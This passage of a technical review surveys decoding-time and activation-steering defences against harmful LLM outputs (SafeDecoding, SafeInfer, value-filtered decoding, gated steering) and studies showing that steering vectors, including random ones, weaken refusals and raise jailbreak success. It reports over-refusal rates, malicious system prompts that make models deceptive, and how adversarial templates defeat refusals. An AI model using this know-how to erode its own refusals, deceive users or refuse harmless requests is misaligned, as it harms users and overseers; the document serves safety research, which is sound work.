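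The second distribution can also come from a second model. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed that tokens that begin a refusal often remain likely even when a jailbreak succeeds. Under one attack, Vicuna-7B gave "Sure" by far the highest probability, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the likely tokens. Their method makes such tokens more likely using an expert, a copy of the model trained further to refuse.

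To build the expert, Xu and colleagues collect 36 harmful requests, let the model answer them, keep the answers that GPT-4 accepts as refusals, and fine-tune on these. At each step, SafeDecoding lists the top tokens of both models and extends the two lists until they share a minimum number of tokens. Within the shared set it computes

$$P'(t) = P(t) + \alpha\,\big(P_e(t) - P(t)\big),$$

where $P_e$ is the expert's distribution, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Unlike ROSE, this formula works with probabilities and not with logits. A fragment like "zas" that goes from 0.001% to 0.01% gains 2.3 in its log-probability but almost nothing in probability, so it cannot win by accident, and the shared list would normally exclude it anyway.

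SafeDecoding applies the formula only to the first few tokens and then returns to ordinary decoding. This limits both the extra computation and the damage to harmless answers.

### SafeInfer, phase one: a vector from demonstrations

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SAFEINFER*, combine an edit to the hidden states with a contrast between distributions. The vector comes from demonstrations, which are harmful questions paired with safe answers:

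1. Build about 100 prompts. Each contains ten demonstrations followed by one more question.
2. Choose the attention heads that matter most, using a ranking from earlier work on function vectors, which measured how much each head contributes across a range of tasks.
3. Run the model on all the prompts and average the output of each chosen head.
4. Add up these averages to get the vector $v$.
5. During generation, add it to the hidden state at layer 9, about a third of the way up: $h' = h + \gamma v$, with $\gamma = 0.5$.

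Unlike the difference of means, this vector involves no subtraction, so $v$ contains anything that the chosen heads produce for every prompt of this form, including whatever represents the question-and-answer format. The heads were also not selected for safety.

### SafeInfer, phase two: removing what a harmful copy prefers

The second phase needs a harmful copy of the model. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tune one on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Let $P_1$ be the next-token distribution of the model with the vector added, and $P_u$ that of the harmful copy. At each step, SafeInfer first forms their "union", which takes the higher of the two probabilities for each token and rescales:

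$$C(t) = \frac{\max\big(P_1(t),\, P_u(t)\big)}{\sum_w \max\big(P_1(w),\, P_u(w)\big)}.$$

It then subtracts almost all of this from the steered distribution:

$$P'(t) \propto P_1(t) - \lambda\,C(t), \qquad \lambda = 0.99.$$

(Here $\lambda$ is the paper's own symbol and has nothing to do with the prompt strength above.) An invented example shows why this works, reading the formula as a subtraction of probabilities:

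| Token | Steered model | Harmful copy | Union | Steered − 0.99 × union | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 55% | 95% | 67.9% | −12.2% | 0% |
| Sorry | 40% | 1% | 28.6% | 11.7% | 89% |
| The | 5% | 4% | 3.6% | 1.5% | 11% |

"Sure" ends up below zero, so it can't be the next token. "Sorry" and "The" keep their ratio of 8 to 1, because for both tokens the union contains the steered model's own probability, scaled by the same factor. Subtracting the harmful copy's distribution directly would have changed the ratio to about 37 to 1, penalising "The" just for being a common word. If the two models' distributions are identical, the subtraction leaves 1% of every probability, and rescaling restores the original distribution.

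The rule can remove a harmless word even when the models nearly agree. Suppose the steered model gives the word 50%, the harmful copy gives it 52%, and the steered model gives every other word at least as much probability as the copy does. The union is then 51%, and 0.99 times that exceeds 50%, so the rule removes the most likely word. The benchmarks show little sign of such damage. Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy went from 46.9% to 46.5% on MMLU and from 22.3% to 22.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

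Like ROSE, SafeInfer needs two forward passes per token, but it runs them on two different models. The harmful copy is fully fine-tuned, so it takes as much memory as the original. The 2024 version of the paper reduces the number of model calls with speculative sampling, which replaces some of the full calculations with guesses that take less compute.

### Results against SafeDecoding and Self-CD

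The version that Banerjee, Layek and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 covers four models and six sets of harmful questions. GPT-4 judged whether each answer raised ethical concerns and agreed with human judges in more than 93% of cases. These are the attack success rates in percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Dataset | Llama-2, no defence | Llama-2, Self-CD | Llama-2, SafeDecoding | Llama-2, SafeInfer | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, Self-CD | Mistral, SafeInfer |
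|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 69.5 | 35.5 | 29.5 |
| AdvBench | 20.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 65.0 | 31.8 | 21.5 |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 59.1 | 37.6 | 34.6 |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 46.7 | 27.0 |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 72.4 | 63.6 | 48.3 |
| HarmEval | 21.6 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 35.1 | 34.6 | 29.1 |

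SafeInfer has the lowest rate in every row, though some of the margins are small. On DangerousQA, which has 200 questions, it leads SafeDecoding by four answers. The HarmEval result is the least reliable, because the demonstrations and the harmful copy's training data both come from that dataset and the paper mentions no held-out questions.

Averaged over the six datasets, the method removed about 85% of the harmful answers in Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B and 90% in Llama-2, but only 46% in Mistral. Banerjee and colleagues give no SafeDecoding result for Mistral because, they say, they did not know the expert's training data. Xu and colleagues do describe how to generate it, however.

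The Self-CD columns are puzzling because, at its default strength, Self-CD makes a model refuse less than it would without a safety prompt, yet here it cut harmful answers in Llama-2 by about 70%. Banerjee and colleagues do not give the value of $\alpha$. Any value below 1 would preserve part of the safety prompt's effect, which would explain the drop. If they used such a value, these columns show the effect of a weakened safety prompt rather than of Self-CD as intended.

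Five types of jailbreak, tested on Llama-2 with AdvBench requests, succeeded 29% to 52% of the time without a defence, 5% to 13% with SafeDecoding and 0% to 7% with SafeInfer. The two defences differed most in over-refusal on XSTest, which rose from 17.8% to 80.3% with SafeDecoding and to 20.1% with SafeInfer. The comparison doesn't include Self-CD, the one method designed to reduce over-refusal.

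### Which phase does the work?

Banerjee and colleagues also ran each phase alone. Averaging their attack success rates over the six datasets gives:

| Intervention | Llama-2 | Edited Llama-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| Vector only | 20.4% | 28.6% | 55.5% |
| Harmful-copy contrast only | 4.3% | 2.7% | 34.9% |
| Both (SafeInfer) | 3.1% | 1.6% | 31.7% |

The contrast accounts for nearly all of the effect. In Llama-2 the contrast alone achieves 95% of the total reduction, and on AdvBench it does slightly better than with the vector (1.9% against 2.7%). The vector by itself is unreliable. On HarmEval, it raised attack success against Mistral from 35.1% to 46.4%.

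The edited model is Llama-2 after ROME, a method that rewrites single facts in the weights. Banerjee and colleagues included it because such edits can weaken safety. Editing raised attack success from 31.6% to 43.6% on NicheHazardQA but halved it on HEx-PHI. SafeInfer reduced the edited model's attack success to zero on four of the six datasets. SafeDecoding averaged 3.2% on this model, slightly worse than the contrast alone and further behind the full SafeInfer method.

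Adding the vector to the contrast helped a little in all three models, even where the vector alone did harm. Much of the gain in Mistral comes from NicheHazardQA's questions about fake news and propaganda, where attack success was 68% without a defence, 74% with the vector alone, 66% with the contrast alone and 30% with both. Nothing in the method explains why combining the two should help so much on this topic but not on others, so the result may be partly chance.

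### Does the advantage depend on the prompt style?

The results so far use plain questions. For TechHazardQA, Banerjee and colleagues also tried two styles that disguise the request as a programming task. The "instruction-centric" style asks the model to write a function that performs the harmful act, with numbered steps such as checking the inputs. The "chain-of-thought" style also asks for step-by-step code generation. Attack success rates in percent were:

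| Method | Llama-2, plain | Llama-2, instruction | Llama-2, chain of thought | Mistral, plain | Mistral, instruction | Mistral, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 72.4 | 57.6 | 41.4 |
| Self-CD | 20.0 | 40.3 | 36.1 | 63.6 | 55.4 | 40.1 |
| SafeDecoding | 9.1 | 27.0 | 19.3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Contrast only | 8.9 | 28.3 | 16.9 | 50.6 | 47.9 | 36.3 |
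| SafeInfer | 6.1 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 34.9 |

SafeInfer comes first in every prompt style, but the size of its advantage varies with the style. In Llama-2, it leads SafeDecoding by 3 points on plain questions, 10 on the instruction style and 4 on chain of thought. In Mistral, it removes a third of the harmful answers to plain questions but only a sixth of those in the chain-of-thought style.

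SafeInfer's large lead in the instruction style comes from the vector, which lowers attack success from 28.3% to 16.6% when added to the contrast. The demonstrations may explain this drop, since both examples printed in the paper's appendix begin with "Write a function that performs", the same opening as the instruction style. If most of the demonstrations look like this, the vector may partly encode refusal of requests in that format, and it might help less against a disguise that the demonstrations don't include. The lead also nearly disappears in the edited model, where attack success in the instruction style is 23.7% with SafeInfer and 24.4% with SafeDecoding.

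### The missing safety prompt

None of these tests includes a plain safety prompt, the simplest defence and the one most users would try first. The plain style also tells the model to give only the answer, which may discourage it from refusing. The undefended rates are therefore easy to improve on. A prompt alone, without any contrast, moved Alpaca-7B from 25% to 69% on DangerousQA, and in the RDS experiments the official safety prompt alone stopped all of Llama 2's harmful answers on HEx-PHI. SafeInfer left 3.6%, but with a different judge and a much higher starting rate, so the two results cannot be ranked. Banerjee and colleagues suggest combining SafeInfer with a system prompt but did not test this.

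SafeInfer may cause less over-refusal than a safety prompt. Shi and colleagues found that the safety prompt raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 38% to 54%, whereas SafeInfer raised them by about 2 points in its own tests. A fair comparison would test the same model with a well-written prompt, with SafeInfer and with both, using the same judge to count harmful answers and needless refusals.

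## What an intervention adds when outputs are already mostly safe

Most of the gains so far come from models or prompts that produced a lot of harmful text. Even SASA's large gains on an instruction-tuned model came from prompts that led it to write something toxic 89% of the time. In ordinary use, such a model's output is already mostly safe, so an intervention has little harmful text to remove and could disturb many harmless tokens.

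### What a penalty does to a small probability

Suppose the unsafe candidates for the next token have a total probability $p$, and an intervention lowers all their logits by $d$. Their new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-d}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-d}}.$$

With $d = 2$, this gives:

| Penalised tokens | Probability before | Probability after | Change | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
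| Unsafe | 50% | 11.9% | −38.1 points | 0.33 |
| Unsafe | 1% | 0.14% | −0.9 points | 0.006 |
| Harmless, by mistake | 30% | 5.5% | −24.5 points | 0.19 |

Correctly penalizing the unsafe 1% of outputs reduces their share by less than a percentage point, while the mistaken penalty moves the distribution 32 times as far from the reference. The main drawback of steering a safe model is therefore imprecise targeting.

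Small gains at each step can still add up over a reply. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% risk of an unsafe token, the chance of at least one is 18%, and the penalty reduces that chance to 2.7%. However, any mistakes the penalty introduces also accumulate over those steps.

### Filtering tokens by their value

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, designed a method that leaves most safe text alone. It scores each candidate token by its value, which is the probability that the complete reply will be safe if the model picks this token and then continues without intervention:

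$$V(t) = P(\text{complete reply is safe} \mid \text{prompt, text so far, } t).$$

A harmless word can have a low value because of what tends to follow it. In one example from the paper, a user asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, and the reply reached the words "tamper with fire hydrants without". The unmodified model continued with "permission" and then gave a step-by-step guide. With the filter, the model continued with "authorization" and advised against trying. The two words mean almost the same thing, so a table of word scores could hardly have separated them.

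The method removes every token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and rescales the rest:

$$P'(t) = \frac{P(t)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(t) \ge c\}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u:\,V(u) \ge c} P(u).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Einbinder and colleagues prove that no other distribution that avoids the removed tokens is closer to the reference in KL divergence. The divergence is $\log(1/Z)$, which is zero when every token passes.

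The main alternative multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda V(t)}$. SASA's rule has the same form, with scaled margins in place of values. This invented example compares the two for the first word of a reply:

| Candidate | Probability before | Value | Filter, $c = 0.5$ | Reweighting, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 60% | 0.98 | 61.2% | 77.8% |
| While | 38% | 0.90 | 38.8% | 22.2% |
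| Sure | 2% | 0.20 | 0% | 0.001% |

Both rules remove "Sure". Reweighting also lowers the probability of "While" by 16 percentage points, even though 90% of the replies that start with it would be safe. The filter leaves the ratio of "I" to "While" unchanged.

Errors in the estimated values also affect the filter less than they affect reweighting, unless much of the probability belongs to tokens with values close to the threshold $c$. Suppose the estimate for "I" is 0.1 too low and the one for "While" is 0.1 too high. Reweighting then gives "While" 68% instead of 22%, but the filter's output doesn't change because both words still pass.

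The method draws one token from the model and checks its value. If the token fails, the method draws 39 more and uses the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does. Most tokens in safe text pass on the first attempt, so the method rarely computes the extra hidden states that SASA needs at every step.

### Bounding unnecessary interventions

An intervention is unnecessary if the unmodified model would have finished the reply safely but the filter rejects one of its tokens along the way. With exact values, Einbinder and colleagues can limit how often this happens. Their bound contains an average over prompts, which simplifies to

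$$P(\text{intervention} \mid \text{safe reply}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{u}{1-u},$$

where $u$ is the share of the model's replies that are unsafe. At $c = 0.5$, the bound is 16% for a model with 14% unsafe replies and 1% for a model with 1% unsafe replies. A filter with exact values would therefore interfere less as the model became safer, while a fixed penalty on certain words would be just as disruptive as before.

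The proof tracks the probability of the text so far among unsafe replies to the prompt, divided by its probability among safe ones. This ratio starts at 1, and among safe replies its expected next value always equals its current value. Since the ratio is also non-negative, by Ville's inequality it has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ in a safe reply. The value of the text can fall below $c$ only if the ratio gets large, so this rarely happens in safe replies.

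Exact values are not available, and this argument may fail with estimates. Einbinder and colleagues therefore choose the threshold by testing it on held-out safe replies. For each reply, they record the lowest estimated value at any token, which shows whether a given threshold would have interrupted it. They then pick the highest threshold that interrupts few enough of these replies. With 860 safe replies and a target rate $\alpha$ of 5%, for example, the threshold may interrupt at most 42.

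This procedure keeps the expected rate of unnecessary interventions at or below $\alpha$ for any score, even a bad one. A bad score leads to a lower threshold, so the filter catches less unsafe text. The guarantee assumes that new prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and it can fail if users start asking different kinds of questions.

### Where the safety signal comes from

The estimates come from a small three-layer network that Einbinder and colleagues train to predict, from the generating model's hidden state at each token, whether the finished reply will be safe. They train it on 16 or 24 sampled replies to each of 5,000 prompts, with safety labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Averaged over each quarter of a reply, the scores separate safe from unsafe replies with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96. The scores are less accurate as probabilities, with an average calibration error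 of 13 to 20 percentage points, so the threshold needs the testing described above.

A linear margin could replace the network. The procedure for choosing the threshold would work unchanged, because it only needs a score that is higher for safer text. But SASA's boundary is fitted to the ends of finished comments, so it measures how toxic the text is now, while a value predicts how the reply will end. A boundary fitted to hidden states from the middle of replies, labelled by the final outcome, would work better. Its offset would also matter, whereas in SASA the offset cancels out. Einbinder and colleagues did not compare their network with a linear score, so how much accuracy the replacement would lose is unknown.

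### Results on safety, helpfulness and similarity

The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B, with prompts from three datasets that include many harmful requests. Without a filter, 84% of replies were safe on HH-RLHF, 86% on BeaverTails and 76% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows results for two of the datasets, but the paper does not specify which model produced them. "Unchanged" is the share of replies identical to the unmodified model's.

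| Target rate $\alpha$ | Safe, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF | Unchanged, HH-RLHF | Safe, BeaverTails | Helpful, BeaverTails | Unchanged, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | not reported | 100% | 86% | not reported | 100% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
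| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

The standard errors are up to 2.7 points for safety and 3.5 for helpfulness, so neighbouring rows often don't differ clearly.

At the gentlest setting, the filter changed about 15% of replies but did not make them measurably safer. If it changed 5% of the safe replies, as intended, it must have changed at least three quarters of the unsafe ones. The filter apparently detected most of the unsafe replies but did not fix them. A low threshold explains this, because it removes only the worst tokens and allows any continuation that is slightly better.

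Stronger settings did improve safety. On HH-RLHF, $\alpha = 45\%$ cut unsafe replies from 16% to 6.5%, but it changed more than half of all replies, and about two thirds of those had already been safe. At 85%, the method often found no acceptable token on this dataset and used the best of 40 rejected ones. Einbinder and colleagues advise against this setting.

The judge counted a reply as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if the user asked for help with a crime. It counted refusals and safe alternatives as unhelpful, so a safer reply to a harmful request almost automatically scores as less helpful. Among safe replies, the filter caused no significant loss of helpfulness.

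The filter's clearest advantage is that it stays closer to the original model than the three competing methods, which used the same value estimates but changed every reply. Their trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar to the filter's or worse, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the filter had no advantage. In one comparison on HH-RLHF, 93.5% of replies were safe with the filter and 90.5% with reweighting. But reweighting was at its weakest setting, which changes the odds between two tokens by at most 22% per step.

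Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged both the training data and the final results, so the filter may partly have learned this judge's tendencies. The judge's ratings matched the researchers' on 91% of a balanced sample of 280 replies.

In three of the paper's six printed examples, the filter turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. In one, the model declined a question about Molotov cocktails and suggested reading about their history. The filter replaced a word in the middle of the refusal, and the new version then described what the cocktails contain. Filtering with exact values can't lower the expected safety of replies, but that doesn't guarantee that each individual reply stays as safe.

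### Steering only the tokens below a boundary

A gate can also control when steering edits the hidden states. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B. They gave each model a malicious system prompt with instructions to be deceptive or dismissive, and steered it towards honesty and compassion. They did not test refusals.

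A logistic regression separates hidden states from good and bad replies, which gives a direction $\hat v$ of length 1. Each token's hidden state has a projection $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$, and the classifier's boundary lies at a projection of $m$. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. The two gated methods change only tokens with $\rho < m$:

$$\text{StTP: } h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v, \qquad \text{StMP: } h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,\hat v.$$

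StTP (steer-to-target-projection) moves every such token to the same target $s$, which lies $\alpha$ standard deviations above the mean of the good examples. StMP (steer-to-mirror-projection) moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary, and at $\alpha = 1$ it reflects the token to the same distance on the other side. (In both, $\alpha$ is a strength and has nothing to do with the target rate above.) For example, with $m = 0$ and $s = 2$:

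| Projection before | Fixed vector of length 4 | StTP | StMP, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| −4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The fixed vector pushes a token at 3 further even though it is already on the good side of the boundary, while the gated methods, StMP and StTP, leave it unchanged. The two gated methods differ most for the token at −0.1, which StMP barely moves but StTP moves by more than 2. StMP therefore does much less damage when a neutral token lands just below the boundary by accident.

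These results are for Llama at the chosen settings. A language model scored traits and coherence from 0 to 100. MMLU accuracy without steering was 82.2%.

| Setting | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
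| StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

All three methods undid much of the malicious prompt's effect. Gating did not improve this, and in Qwen the fixed vector restored honesty best (80, against 66 for StTP and 54 for StMP) with equal coherence. Coherence was similar across methods partly because Herbster and colleagues only accepted settings that kept at least 90% of the normal score. The methods differ more clearly on MMLU, whose questions need no correction. StMP lost about 3 points there with the honesty vector and almost none with the compassion vector.

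StTP with the honesty vector did worse on MMLU than steering every token. Neutral text in Llama falls around or below the honesty boundary, so StTP steered tokens in ordinary exam questions, moving each steered token to a target 36 standard deviations above the average honest example. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest replies, not on neutral text such as exam questions. Setting the boundary with neutral text, as value-filtered decoding does with safe replies, might prevent this, but the paper doesn't test it.

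The gated methods also did better in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues had the steered model talk to a simulated user for 5 turns about a failure it was supposed to hide, or to a distressed person for 10 turns. All three methods maintained the desired trait. With the fixed vector, coherence declined over the 10 turns, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%. This share rose less with StTP and did not rise with StMP. StMP also repeated the least from earlier turns.

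A logit adjustment could not fully reproduce these results. When the researchers steered the generated tokens but not the prompt, honesty in Llama reached only 38 to 42, whichever method they used. Much of the benefit therefore comes from changing how the model represents the malicious prompt, which logit adjustments do not change.

One argument for keeping a gate on in a safe model is that the model may not stay safe. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which lowered its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Using the vector from the original model, StMP raised the score to 74.6% and StTP raised it to 79.4%. The gate added no measurable delay.

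### Floor effects in benchmarks

When a model rarely fails, tests can hardly measure an improvement. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) compared five steering methods on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to reduce bias, hallucination and refusal. They did not try to increase refusal, because earlier work had found that adding the refusal vector makes models refuse everything, and because the models' attack success rates were already below 5%, which left almost no room for improvement.

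When attacks rarely succeed even without steering, a small test set can't reliably distinguish a useful defence from a useless one. By a rough calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in attack success from 4% to 2%, an experiment needs about 1,100 prompts with steering and another 1,100 without. Detecting a drop from 40% to 20% takes only about 80 each.

How much an intervention can improve safety depends on the prompts as well as the model. Siu and colleagues used plain harmful requests, and jailbreaks would leave more room for improvement.

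To compare behaviours with different starting points, Siu and colleagues divide each improvement by the largest one possible:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{y_{\text{steered}} - y}{1 - y},$$

where $y$ is the score without steering. Going from 50% to 75% and going from 96% to 98% both count as 0.5. This is fair to methods that start from a high score, but it also magnifies noise. At a starting score of 96%, a random change of one point counts as 0.25.

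Side effects have no such limit, because other behaviours may have plenty of room to get worse. Siu and colleagues measure them as the root mean square of the changes in all behaviours that the vector does not target. In Llama, side effects averaged more than 10 points on social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and on moral and political judgements. Side effects on reasoning averaged less than 2 points in every model. A knowledge or reasoning test alone would have missed most of the disturbance.

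Two safeguards reduced side effects. The first rejected any combination of layer and strength that moved the next-token distribution on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this limit, side effects often more than doubled when the target was refusal or hallucination. The second, a gate, allowed steering only if the prompt's hidden state resembled a reference vector. When the target was refusal, the gate kept the full effect of unrestricted steering, with side effects close to those under the KL limit. The vector here removed refusals, so this is evidence about gates, not about making models safer. For bias, the gate opened too often because the test prompts were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set it.

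### When an intervention is worth it

The trade-off comes down to a simple comparison. Let $u$ be the share of unsafe replies, $r$ the fraction of them that the intervention removes, and $\alpha$ the fraction of safe replies that it changes. If changing a safe reply does $k$ times as much harm as removing an unsafe one does good, the intervention pays off when

$$u\,r > (1-u)\,\alpha\,k.$$

On HH-RLHF with $\alpha = 45\%$, value-filtered decoding changed about four safe replies for every unsafe one it removed. If only 1% of a model's replies were unsafe and the filter worked equally well, it would change 75 safe replies for every unsafe one it removed. That may be acceptable if the changes are as small as replacing "permission" with "authorization", but not if they disrupt refusals.

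Better scores would improve this ratio far more than stronger steering would. With exact values and a threshold of 0.5, the filter would change at most 1% of such a model's safe replies. If it removed unsafe replies at the same rate as before, it would change fewer than two safe replies for each unsafe one removed. An intervention refines a safe distribution when its score clearly separates the few unsafe continuations from the rest and the harmless ones keep their relative probabilities. It merely disturbs the distribution when harmless tokens get different scores, as "and" and "even" did under SASA, or when ordinary text falls on the wrong side of the boundary.

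Developers can check whether an intervention disrupts replies to harmless prompts before they know whether it improves safety. A few hundred harmless prompts are enough to see how many replies change and whether they get worse, but measuring a safety gain takes thousands of harmful prompts when few outputs are unsafe to begin with.

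## When a steering vector makes an aligned model less safe

Several teams have found that a steering vector built for another purpose, such as tidier formatting, can weaken a model's refusals. Their experiments all edit hidden states, so they don't show how far the results apply to logit adjustments.

### Vectors with side effects on refusals

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tests vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Each vector is a difference of mean hidden states, taken at the answer letter of multiple-choice questions. The tests cover six chat models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma 7B, and Qwen2.5 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B. Steering strength ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, and negative values steer away from the behaviour.

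The models then answered 100 harmful requests, either in plain form or inside one of two simple adversarial templates. One template interferes with the opening of the reply and the other with the wording of refusals. The table shows how far steering moved the attack success rate in either direction, in percentage points, averaged over all behaviours and strengths:

| Model | Plain requests | Opening template | Wording template |
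|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

On plain requests, individual changes were typically below 15 points. With the templates, the largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed most of the problem in the three larger Qwen models. However, an illustration at the start of the paper shows the self-awareness vector alone raising attack success in Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42%, which seems inconsistent with the small changes reported for plain requests.

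It is hard to predict from a behaviour's name whether steering towards it will make attacks more successful. Steering towards sycophancy generally did, as one might expect of a more compliant model. But steering towards coordination with other AIs made attacks less successful, even though it sounds more worrying.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two vectors that a developer might want to use. One makes a model more compliant, and the other makes it answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both were built from harmless examples only. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 0%, but it raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, unlike the compliance vector, isn't aimed at refusals, but it still raised attack success in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 11.5%.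 Under an automated attack that keeps rewriting the request, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate was 77% without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

These changes on plain requests are larger than most that Li and colleagues found. The vectors, strengths, requests and judges all differ, so the modest changes on plain requests in Li and colleagues' experiments are not a general rule.

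### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain their results geometrically. They calculated a refusal direction $\hat r$ as the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions, much as SCANS does. A vector for another behaviour can point partly along $\hat r$ or partly against it, so steering with that vector strengthens or weakens refusals as a side effect.

To test this, they compared each vector's cosine similarity to $\hat r$ with how fast attack success rose with steering strength. The correlation was between −0.78 and −0.99 for every model and type of prompt except Qwen2.5-3B with the opening template. There it was 0.15, but steering hardly changed attack success, so there was little to predict. Each correlation rests on only nine vectors. In the Qwen models, vectors pointing against $\hat r$ also reduced refusals of harmless requests, while vectors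 pointing along it increased them.

If overlap causes the damage, removing it should help. The part of $v$ that lies along $\hat r$ is $(v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$, so the corrected vector is

$$v_\perp = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

In two dimensions, let $\hat r = (1, 0)$ and $v = (-3, 4)$, where the second component produces the intended behaviour. The dot product is −3, so the formula adds 3 to the first component and gives $(0, 4)$, which removes the push against refusal and leaves the intended part unchanged.

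In the real models, the correction reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%, and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B. Overlap with $\hat r$ therefore causes some of the damage, but most of the damage remains after the correction. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because refusal depends on several directions, not just $\hat r$, and because later layers may turn the corrected vector back into something that affects refusal.

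The overlap explanation also has trouble accounting for the effect of random vectors. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions to the hidden states of several models and found that harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The abstract of a later version gives a lower range of 1% to 13%. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so overlap with $\hat r$ can hardly be the cause. However, the vectors were 0.75 to 2 times as long as an average hidden state, and adding vectors that large may disrupt whatever the later layers need to recognise a harmful request.

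### Reducing over-refusal without losing safety

Developers who steer against over-refusal want to weaken mistaken refusals and keep justified ones. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five ways of doing this on four instruction-tuned models. The methods included a difference of means, a linear classifier and vectors trained by gradient descent. In the main experiments, every method was also designed to protect justified refusals. Four included refusals of harmful requests among the examples to steer towards. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, uses the projection formula above to remove the direction of justified refusals from the direction of mistaken ones.

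The table shows the score without steering, followed by the range of changes, in percentage points, across the five methods. Safety scores are based on ratings by Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84% (+4 to +10) | 97% (−10 to +1) | 55% (−30 to −19) |
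| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84% (+4 to +10) | 88% (−3 to +5) | 60% (−18 to −5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 68% (+16 to +32) | 95% (−8 to +1) | 92% (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% (+9 to +18) | 92% (+4) | 60% (−16 to −10) |

All five methods made every model less safe under adversarial prompts, though most of the vectors would pass the usual checks. On PHTest, the test set behind the table's first column of scores, all five made the models more willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the hard part of OR-Bench, four of the methods did so in every model. The exception was the supervised steering vector, which is trained directly to make the example answers more likely. It lowered the share of requests answered by 21 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and hardly changed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Fluency, general knowledge and school mathematics mostly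 held up. Safety on plain harmful requests mostly did too, but it fell by 7 to 10 points with some methods in the two Llama models.

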